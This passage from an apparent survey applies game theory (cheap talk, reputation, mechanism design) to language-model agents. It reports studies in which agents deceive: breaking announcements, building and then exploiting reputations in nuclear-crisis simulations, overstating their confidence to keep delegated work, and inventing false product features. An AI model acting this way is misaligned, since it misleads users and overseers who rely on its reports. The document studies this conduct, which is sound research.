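Breaking an announcement is not always selfish. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so ordering the expensive dish is the dominant strategy, although everyone would be better off if all ordered the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced "cheap" but ordered "expensive", and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2.00 each. Groups of Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they did so by announcing "expensive" and ordering "cheap", and earned 2.99.

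Mixed groups did worse. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama seemed to treat announcements of "cheap" as commitments, and it didn't learn otherwise in ten rounds. Claude and GPT agents at first misled one another but soon announced "expensive" truthfully. Equilibrium theory predicts that rational players ignore promises to order the cheap dish. The prediction fits the behavior of Claude and GPT but not that of Llama. Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in most of the other games, where trusting an announcement doesn't earn money for the player who made it.

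Cheap talk may make small language models act more consistently. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of models with 7–9 billion parameters play four two-action games for ten rounds. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with a one-sentence message before each round. Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five. They also raised cooperation and payoffs.

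Most of the average effect comes from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched in more than 90% of rounds when they couldn't talk, even in a game where one action is dominant. For the other two models, switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Some of the effect has little to do with communication. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text, Qwen's expected switching still fell by 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 points with the real message.

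### Committing to an information policy

The biased adviser would like to promise honesty but can't make the promise binding. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal. The sender chooses the rule before learning the state, and the receiver sees it.

In the machine inspection discussed earlier, a seller who could see the machine's condition and simply talk would always call the machine sound. The buyer would therefore ignore the seller and, with even odds that the machine is broken, never buy. By committing to the lenient inspection, the seller makes a sale 75% of the time, but the buyer's average gain is zero, compared with 0.5 under the accurate inspection. Commitment never leaves the sender worse off, but it may not help the receiver. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) derives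 a bound on how much the receiver keeps in one such setting, where a single sender wants as many "yes" decisions as possible.

The laptop adviser and the receiver would both do better if the adviser could commit in advance to how it reports. The adviser's average loss is the receiver's plus b², which is fixed, so the adviser would commit to revealing everything.

Experts disagree about whether cheap talk is the right model for AI. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose it because an AI adviser usually speaks after seeing the facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. Others argue that a company commits itself when it releases a model with fixed weights. The answer seems to depend on what users can observe. A customer who asks one question can't tell what the shop's agent would have said if the facts had been different, but a firm that has compared thousands of the agent's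 answers with the truth has a good idea of the agent's policy, much like the decoder in the adviser experiment. Credibility can also build up over repeated dealings.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models' choices of what to disclose come closer to this theory's predictions, which is some evidence that models learn to persuade in the way the theory describes.

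### Competing advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well with several biased advisers when no unbiased one is available. They assume that AI providers commit to rules for how their models converse, and that the user knows these rules and responds optimally. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff, up to a constant and an error of at most ε.

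They give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A suits 60% of patients, drug B suits the rest, and only the AI advisers can tell which patient needs which. The right prescription is worth 1 to the doctor and to each company, and each company also gets 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. If company A sponsored the only adviser, that adviser would reveal nothing, and the doctor would prescribe drug A to everyone. Company A would then earn an average of 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 per patient, compared with 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 if its adviser told the truth.

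Now suppose both companies have advisers. If either adviser switched to telling the doctor the truth, the doctor would prescribe correctly, and company A would earn 2.2 and company B 1.8. In equilibrium neither company gains by switching, so together they must already earn at least 4. Their total is always twice the doctor's payoff plus 2, so the doctor's payoff must be 1, which means every patient gets the right drug.

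The general proof works the same way and shows that if an unbiased adviser could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that adviser. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for users who test all the advisers and then rely on the best one. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach from one user to many.

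The condition on payoffs is much easier to meet than having one unbiased adviser, but it requires biases that offset one another. If both advisers worked for company A, both could stay silent in equilibrium. To test the condition, Collina and colleagues simulated AI providers by rewording a single prompt in up to 100 ways, and found that a weighted mix of the resulting models matched a target set of judgments much better than any one model did. They found the same when they compared how language models and people answered opinion surveys. These tests suggest that scattered errors can cancel out, but they are less informative about commercial incentives, which may bias all providers in the same direction, as they would if every provider earned more when users spent more.

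## Reputation in repeated encounters

A customer has little reason to trust a single answer from a shop's agent. Someone who has bought there for years has more reason, because they know how reliable the shop's past claims were and the shop could lose future sales by misleading them. The standard model of reputation grew out of a puzzle in which this reasoning seems to fail.

### The chain-store paradox

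A chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival sees what happened in earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets a, which is more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain accommodates it, the rival gets b, a number between 0 and 1, and the chain gets 0. If the chain instead starts a price war, the rival gets b − 1 and the chain gets −1.

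In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates and the rival enters. In the town before that, a fight can't change what the last rival will do, so the chain accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters unopposed. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this clash between the reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought that explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality.

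### A small chance of a tough incumbent

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) found a solution that keeps the players rational. Suppose the rivals assign a small probability p to the chain being a commitment type that always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys fighting. Otherwise the chain is an ordinary type with the payoffs above.

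A rival that expects a fight with total probability f earns b(1 − f) + (b − 1)f = b − f by entering, so it enters if f is below b. In the last town only the tough type fights, so f = p and the rival stays out if p is above b.

An ordinary chain loses 1 by fighting in the next-to-last town and gains a if the last rival then stays out. If p is above b, the chain fights for certain, because accommodating would reveal its type. If p is below b, it has to randomize. If it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. Fighting would pay if it never fought, because a fight would then convince the last rival that the chain was tough. So it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's belief to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p/f, where f is the total probability of a fight, so f = p/b. The next-to-last rival therefore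 stays out if p/b is above b, which means p is above b².

Repeating the step for earlier towns shows that, with n rivals left, the next one stays out if p is above bⁿ. For b = 1/2 and n = 10, bⁿ is 1/1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough keeps out all rivals except, at most, the last nine.

Kreps and Wilson trace the end of the game for p = 1/10 and b = 1/2. Every rival stays out until three are left, because 1/10 is above 1/16 but below 1/8. The third-from-last rival enters, and an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3, so the rival faces a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 and earns 0.1 on average. If the chain accommodates, everyone knows it is ordinary, and the last two rivals also enter. If it fights, the belief that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, which leaves the next rival indifferent. That rival stays out with probability 1/a. The chain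 therefore loses 1 by fighting but gains a × 1/a = 1 on average from the next rival, so it is willing to randomize. If the next rival enters, an ordinary chain again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises the belief to 1/2.

The chain never has to fight in the earlier towns. An observer would see only that rivals stay out, and could not tell whether the chain's reputation for toughness deters them or they have no interest in the market.

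This is essentially the only sequential equilibrium if fighting never makes the chain look less tough. Without that restriction, there are also odd ones. For example, with two rivals left and p = 2/3, both types might accommodate the first rival because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. An ordinary chain with a discount factor below 1/(a + 1) cares too little about the future to fight, so it accommodates the first rival that enters. Paul Milgrom pointed out that fighting can be profitable even when every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as the rivals aren't sure that the others know it.

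Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival that has many chances to enter and might itself be a tough type that always enters. Both firms then have a reputation to protect. They keep fighting, each with a small probability of giving in each round, until one gives in.

### A limit on surprises

The chain-store result depends on particular payoffs and on a restriction on beliefs. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a guarantee that holds in every Nash equilibrium for a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each care only about their own round. The long-lived player would like to commit to some action, called its Stackelberg action, and the opponents assign a positive prior probability μ to a type that always takes it.

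Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof. Each time the player takes the action, Bayes' rule divides the opponents' belief in the commitment type by the probability they had given to that action. If they had thought it 50% likely, for instance, their belief doubles. A belief can't exceed 1, so the number of rounds in which opponents give the action a probability of π or less is at most

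ln μ / ln π.

With μ = 0.001 and π = 1/2, this is 9.97, so opponents can be that wrong at most nine times.

Suppose a repair service can work carefully or carelessly, and customers buy its full service only if they think careful work is more likely than not. Careful work earns the repair service 2 if the customer buys the full service and −1 otherwise. If it always works carefully, it earns −1 at most nine times, in the worst case in the first nine rounds. With discount factor δ, its average payoff is therefore at least 2δ⁹ − (1 − δ⁹), which is 1.74 if δ is 0.99 but only 0.16 if δ is 0.9.

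The guarantee applies to the player's payoffs and doesn't predict its behavior. It also requires opponents to see each action. If the opponent moves first, as in the chain-store game, a tough chain that goes unchallenged looks the same as an ordinary one, so Levine and Fudenberg had to modify the result. Opponents must also be short-sighted, which most earlier work assumed, as Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) note. An opponent that looks ahead may not respond to the play it expects in the current round, because it is also considering later rounds.

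### Noise and outside news

Customers often see only whether a repaired machine works, and careful repairs sometimes fail. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their guarantee to such cases. But Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that when opponents see actions only through noise, a player's false reputation about its type eventually disappears. The two results are compatible because a patient player can earn most of its payoff before it loses that reputation.

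Opponents may also learn about the player from other sources. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a noisy public signal of the chain's type to the chain-store game. The signal arrives after every round, and the chain can't influence it. On average, the signal lowers an ordinary chain's reputation, so a reputation won by fighting doesn't last.

They prove that in long games the chain deters everyone at the start, however small p is, only if the cost of a fight is no more than some threshold. Without news, a patient chain would fight at almost any cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, it would fight if the cost were up to 19 times the profit from one deterred rival. With news, the threshold stays finite however patient the chain is. As the chain becomes more patient, the threshold approaches the profit from one deterred rival times (T − 1). Here T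 is the average number of rounds that news takes to reduce a low reputation from its level just after a fight to the level at which rivals enter.

For example, suppose a rival gains 1 if accommodated and loses 1 if fought, and the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean that is 1 higher for the tough type. By Dilmé and Kolb's formulas, the limit is then between 2.1 and 4.9 times the profit from deterring one rival. If fights cost more than the limit and p is small enough, even the first rival enters.

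Published tests of an AI agent's underlying model give opponents information about the agent from outside their own encounters with it. An agent that poses as a stubborn bargainer will not fool opponents for long if these tests show that agents built on its model give in. A reputation based on its principal's private instructions may last longer, because the tests don't reveal those instructions.

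### What reputation requires of software

A commitment type is more plausible when the player is software, because a developer can program an agent to fight every time. The theory's other requirements are less certain to hold. The agent needs a lasting identity, but its operator can abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one, or put a different model behind an old account. Its opponents need memory, and a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it. If opponents change from round to round, they need a record of what the agent did to others. They must also act on what they know, because a bad reputation does not hurt an agent if its customers come back anyway. A platform can supply accounts and records, or set penalties itself.

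### Customers who came back anyway

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market for expert services, such as car repair. In each market, four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. A customer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert could tell which. The cheap treatment, which cost the expert 2, solved only small problems, while the expensive one, which cost 6, solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and get 1.6. Experts could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, or by charging the price of the expensive treatment for the cheap one.

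In some markets the experts kept the same names throughout, so a customer could avoid an expert who had left their problem unsolved. In the others, the names were shuffled every round. The table shows total income over the 16 rounds when no rules restricted the experts, averaged over 15 markets of each kind. Four customers who always stayed out would have earned 102 in total.

| Experts' instructions | Customers can identify experts | Customers' income | Experts' income |
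|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | No | 160 | 84 |
| Maximize own payoff | Yes | 55 | 100 |
| No stated goal | No | 103 | 131 |
| No stated goal | Yes | 184 | 138 |

Letting customers identify experts helped them a great deal in one case and hurt them badly in the other, but it made the experts little more honest in either. Experts with no stated goal gave the cheap treatment for 99.8% of big problems when customers couldn't identify them and 86.7% when they could. Experts told to maximize their own payoff gave it for 100% in both conditions. In an earlier experiment with people and almost the same design, this rate fell from 73% to 64% when customers could identify experts, and overcharging fell from 79% to 62%.

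Erlei and Meub attribute this to the customers, who seemed to look mainly at prices. When self-interested experts cut their prices, almost all customers were buying by the fourth round. They kept buying from experts they could identify, even though they would have earned nearly twice as much by staying out of the market. The experts' instructions mattered far more than their reputations. Identifiable experts who were told to care about fairness or about the two sides' total payoff undertreated at most 5% of big problems.

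Standard theory, following Selten's argument, predicts that names make no difference here, because everyone knows that the experts are selfish and that the game ends after round 16. If customers thought there was even a modest chance that an expert was honest by nature, Kreps and Wilson's reasoning would instead predict that selfish experts behave well early on and cheat near the end. The self-interested experts cheated throughout, as Selten's argument predicts, but for a different reason. Cheating lost them so few customers in any round that they had no need to look ahead to the last one. These results come from a single model, however, and each customer knew only its own history, so a public record might have worked better.

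### Public records and cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave agents a record of how others had been treated. They tested six language models on four games, including the prisoners' dilemma, where staying silent counts as cooperating and testifying as defecting. They told every model to maximize its own points. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so the models could not reason backwards from a known last round.

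In one version, players kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In another, they got new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A third version added what the partners' earlier partners had done before that. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged:

| Setting | Average payoff |
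|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 |
| Repeated, same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 |
| New partners, longer record | 0.23 |

In this kind of reputation, players cooperate because a bad record would lead later partners to defect against them, and no hidden type is involved. In the prisoners' dilemma used here, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If one defection ends all cooperation, the defector gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so defecting isn't worthwhile when the chance of another round is above 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with either the same or changing partners. They also note that constant defection is still an equilibrium, so both the high and the low figures in the table are consistent with the theory.

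The models punished partners who had defected in the previous round by defecting against them 80–100% of the time. But they didn't reward good behaviour, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A player therefore had little to gain from a good record.

The models did slightly worse with the longer record, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The longer record should have helped, because it shows whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish someone else. More surprisingly, in the prisoners' dilemma, records worked better when the game was less likely to continue, even though in theory a good reputation is less valuable when the game is likely to end sooner.

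### Confidence as a way to stay employed

An agent may also manage its reputation through what it says about itself. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. Before each task, the agent learns whether it is likely to succeed and sends a cheap-talk report of high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. She learns a task's outcome only if she delegates it.

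Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then earn a fee by making a false report, with no penalty.

A strategic agent exaggerates more when it has a better reputation. If its reputation is good enough that the user would still delegate after a failure, the agent always reports high confidence. If one failure would end the relationship, the agent weighs the fee it can get now against the risk of losing the next one if it fails. An agent that cares enough about the next fee exaggerates only some of the time.

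Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place in 100 situations that varied in how much the user trusted it and how much the future counted, and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. Where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate every time, it exaggerated 72% of the time. It was more honest than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated its reputation. Where the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe, it behaved much as the theory says an agent with a fragile reputation should. In 95% of cases it made the best choice given the payoffs it said it expected, so most of the departure from equilibrium seems to come from its beliefs.

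The model also exaggerated on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the questions right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in average confidence between them fell from 29 points to 14.

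To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues calculated the payoff of a user who took the reports from the 100 situations at face value. She lost 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent exaggerated would have recovered less than a third of that loss, because the agent gave confident reports on both easy tasks and most hard ones, so those reports contained little information. A user could subtract the biased laptop adviser's exaggeration because that adviser gave a different number for every state.

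### Reputations in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced a step and privately chose one to take. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software kept a memory of the opponent's behaviour that faded over time, except for major betrayals.

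In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne sums up the pattern as models that "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them".

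This resembles the end of the chain-store game, where an ordinary chain stops protecting its reputation as the future runs out. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case. It was mostly restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign, but its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted restraint, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced.

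The evidence for deliberate reputation-building is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. The prompts made each model assess its own and its opponent's credibility every turn, which encourages it to write about reputation whether or not reputation affects its choices. The deadlines came with different crisis stories, which may explain part of the change. Toughness also deterred opponents less than it does in the chain-store model. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

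## Rules that bring out private information

Mechanism design is the study of which rules would lead players to reveal their private information, whereas the analysis so far took the rules as fixed and predicted how such players would behave. Anyone who runs a marketplace for AI agents has to consider which rules would do this when deciding how the agents make offers and what they pay.

### The revelation principle

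A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what players report or do into an outcome and payments. In a direct mechanism, each player reports its type to a referee. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) calls a direct mechanism incentive compatible if honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so that no type gains by reporting falsely when the others are honest. In a strategy-proof mechanism, such as the second-price auction, honest reporting is a best response whatever the others do. Participation is voluntary if every type expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

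There are endless possible mechanisms, but the revelation principle lets a designer consider only direct ones in which honesty is an equilibrium. For every equilibrium of every mechanism, one of these produces the same outcomes. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. The equilibrium strategies specify what each type does.
2. Let the players report their types to a referee, who works out what those types would have done and carries out the result.
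3. Suppose a player gained by reporting some other type. It would then have gained in the original mechanism by acting as that other type does, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

In the direct version of the first-price auction with two bidders, for example, the bidders report their values and the winner pays half its report, which is what it would have bid. A bidder with a value of 0.8 that reported 0.6 would in effect bid 0.3 instead of 0.4 and earn less on average.

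Lecture notes from Ohio State University list two assumptions behind the revelation principle. Direct mechanisms must cost nothing to run, and the referee must stick to the rules even after learning everyone's type. A marketplace operator who learns that a buyer would pay $800 may be tempted to charge $800. The principle also assumes that the players find the honest equilibrium, even if the direct mechanism has other equilibria.

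### Why honest trade costs too much

Suppose a seller owns an item that a buyer may want. Each privately knows what the item is worth to it, and these two amounts, the seller's cost and the buyer's value, are independent. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the ranges of possible costs and values overlap, and every amount in each range is possible, no mechanism can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

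- make honest reporting an equilibrium
- keep participation voluntary
- produce a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

To see why, suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller with a cost of 0.5 could claim 0.6. It would then get the same payments as a seller whose cost is 0.6, and keep an extra 0.1 whenever it sold. So it will report its cost honestly only if doing so earns it at least that much more than the seller with a cost of 0.6 earns. If the buyer and seller trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, a seller with cost c sells with probability 1 − c. Adding up these advantages from a cost of 1 down to c shows that the seller must earn at least (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same argument, a buyer with value v must earn at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6.

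The buyer and seller must therefore gain at least 1/3 in total, on average, to report honestly, but trade creates only 1/6, so someone else would have to contribute the missing 1/6. The revelation principle extends this result to any way of bargaining, including free conversation between two AI agents.

The theorem doesn't apply if every possible value is above every possible cost, because both sides will always accept a fixed price in between. A fixed price can also achieve every worthwhile trade if only a few costs and values are possible. Suppose the cost is 1 or 4 and the value is 0 or 3. Trade is then worthwhile only at a cost of 1 and a value of 3, and both sides accept a price of 2.

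Shared ownership can also remove the temptation to misreport. In an example from the Ohio State notes, two partners each own half of an item. Both report their values, and the one with the higher report buys the other's half for a third of that report. Sellers want to overstate and buyers to understate, but neither partner knows which they will be, and the two temptations cancel out. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that people's wealth doesn't affect how much money an item is worth to them, and find that efficient trade is then possible in some cases.

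### Splitting the difference

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a simple rule that comes fairly close to efficiency. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two.

With the same uniform values and costs, suppose the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. Its asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who bids b, within that range, trades with probability (b − 1/4) × 3/2. When it trades, the average ask is halfway between 1/4 and b, so the average price is 3b/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected payoff is

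(v − 3b/4 − 1/16) × (b − 1/4) × 3/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for a seller facing such bids gives an ask of 2c/3 + 1/4, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 asks about 0.58, so they trade at 0.60. If the buyer's value is 0.7, it bids 0.55 and they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.2. In general, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. This loses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones, so the average gain is still 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism with voluntary participation and no subsidy achieves a higher average gain in this case.

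In the equivalent direct mechanism, the buyer and seller report v and c honestly and trade at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3 if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. These rules already account for the exaggeration in the original game, so neither side has a reason to exaggerate its report.

A broker maximizing its own profit would allow even less trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that its best rule permits a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. A quarter of the worthwhile trades then take place. They produce half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of what they produce.

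The split-the-difference rule also has other equilibria. In one, buyers with values above 0.5 and sellers with costs below 0.5 all name 0.5, while everyone else stays out of the market. This achieves 75% of the possible gains. Even so, *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports that people's offers over 50 rounds agreed well with the type of equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson derived.

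### Obvious strategy-proofness

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that participants may not recognize, trust or follow the honest strategy even when the rules are strategy-proof. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) had two models bid under the same strategy-proof rule for an item worth 90 to them. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The item went to the right bidder every time, so the results would not have shown this difference without the bids.

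People also have trouble bidding as theory predicts in second-price auctions. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, describes an experiment in which prices matched the theory in 76% of ascending auctions but in at most 20% of second-price auctions. Standard theory predicts the same result in both, because choosing when to quit as the price rises amounts to choosing a second-price bid.

Li (2017) explains the difference with a stricter condition in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of following it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has such a strategy.

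Suppose an item is worth $40 to a bidder and the price on the clock is $30. Quitting earns nothing. Staying until $40 may earn something and can't lose money, so the bidder can see without thinking about its rivals that it should stay. With sealed bids, the worst outcome of bidding $40 is losing the auction and earning nothing, while the best outcome of bidding $50 is winning cheaply. To see that $50 is no better, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible highest rival bid. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a player who can't make such comparisons can still recognize it as dominant.

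Obvious strategy-proofness also protects bidders who can't check what the auctioneer is doing. In a second-price auction, an auctioneer who sees sealed bids of $40 and $25 could invent a bid of $39 to raise the winner's price from $25 to $39. In an ascending clock auction, the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone.

In Li's experiment, 144 people played in groups of four. In the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99 in sealed-bid auctions and $1.77 in clock auctions. In a task without bidding, four people received prizes in order of priority. When they submitted rankings of the prizes, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with 7% when they took turns picking. Cursed equilibrium and level-k reasoning predict honest play in both versions, so they can't explain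 these differences.

### Clocks and reworded rules for language models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the same changes help language models. They chose four models that still made many mistakes and had three bidders compete for an item that each valued at between $0 and $49. In some auctions, the models submitted second-price sealed bids. In others, the price rose in 50-cent steps and each model chose whether to stay, without learning when others left. The table shows the average difference between the bid or exit price and the bidder's value. Negative numbers mean underbidding.

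| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

Overbids and underbids partly cancel in these averages, and we can't observe how high the winner of a clock auction would have gone. A fairer comparison ignores the direction of errors and, for the clock, counts only losing bidders. Those bidders missed their values by an average of $0.33 to $1.16, depending on the model, compared with $3.20 for sealed bids overall. The clock clearly helped, though obvious strategy-proofness may not be the whole reason. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which seeing the clock improved bids but bidding step by step had no significant further effect.

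The researchers also kept the sealed bids and changed only the text of the prompt. The next table gives the average error in either direction.

| Text in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.20 |
| Describes what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $1.29 |
| Explains that a bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | $1.95 |
| Says that all bidders are rational and know it | $2.13 |
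| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $4.71 |

In all four models, the two most helpful texts reduced errors and the two most harmful texts increased them. But none of these four effects passes the strictest statistical test, which treats each model as a single observation.

A school-choice task gave similar results. Students rank schools, and a student rejected by one school is considered at the next on their list. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do, so thinking about them can only distract an agent. The models still put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling them that rejections only redirect students and never eliminate them cut this to 0.2%, while asking them to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%.

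It was not possible to tell from the models' explanations which changes worked. The note about winning and paying helped, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Asking about worst cases raised the share of plans that mentioned them from 2% to 43%, but hardly changed the bids. Anyone who rewords the rules for an agent should therefore check its choices rather than its explanations.

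Newer models already bid almost exactly their values under the standard description, so these changes can improve their bids only slightly. Wording can still mislead them, even in a clock auction. Claude Sonnet 5's exit prices differed from its value by an average of $0.49 under one description of the auction and $2.12 under another.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects that payments that reward honesty assume the agent has one true valuation, but a language model's preferences may depend on its prompt. The paper proves that for any payment scheme in a broad family that includes the second-price auction, some set of prompts makes honest reporting worse than lying for at least one agent. This makes the theory less reliable for predicting what agents will report. The theory still provides a standard for judging those reports if the principal has a definite valuation, because the principal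 does best when the agent reports that valuation.

### Penalties based on noisy complaints

Rules can also reward honesty about things other than an item's value. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents reported how confident they were in answers they had already given. When only the most confident agents would be selected, reported confidence was about 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral request. Incentive-compatible payments prevented this distortion, at least when the agents had a tool that calculated what each report would earn.

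An online marketplace often can't calculate such payments, because it never learns whether a seller's claims are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and the operator saw only complaints. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Telling the models to be honest did little to make them so. When they were also told to beat their competitors, 43–93% of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the wording.

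In the researchers' design, each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, and buyers prefer sellers with better reputations. After each round, the seller's reputation falls by

k × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is its complaint rate and k sets the overall severity. The threshold τ is about 0.075, somewhat above the 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, so honest sellers normally lose nothing. The term with λ, which is about 3.6, makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinize their claims less and complain less often. The operator can't measure this effect from complaints and has to assume its size.

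Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold and 91–96% under four other penalty rules. The rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with each of the four models tested.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when the software also added a note to their prompts after their reputation fell. The note said that a recent change to the listing was hurting sales and told the seller to reverse it. When a version of the note stayed in the prompt, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A neutral note of similar length had no effect.

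Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because sellers kept lying when they lost nothing by lying. But those sellers never received the note. The researchers also mention that showing sellers such a note every round, or spelling out the honesty rule, made them honest even then. The note may therefore work largely as an instruction. A marketplace operator also usually can't edit the prompts of other companies' agents, so it could not count on this effect.

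The penalty still limits the harm from dishonest sellers, because sellers with a bad reputation lose customers. This depends on buyers considering reputation, as the simulated buyers are set up to do. Customers in the expert-services experiment described earlier often ignored it.

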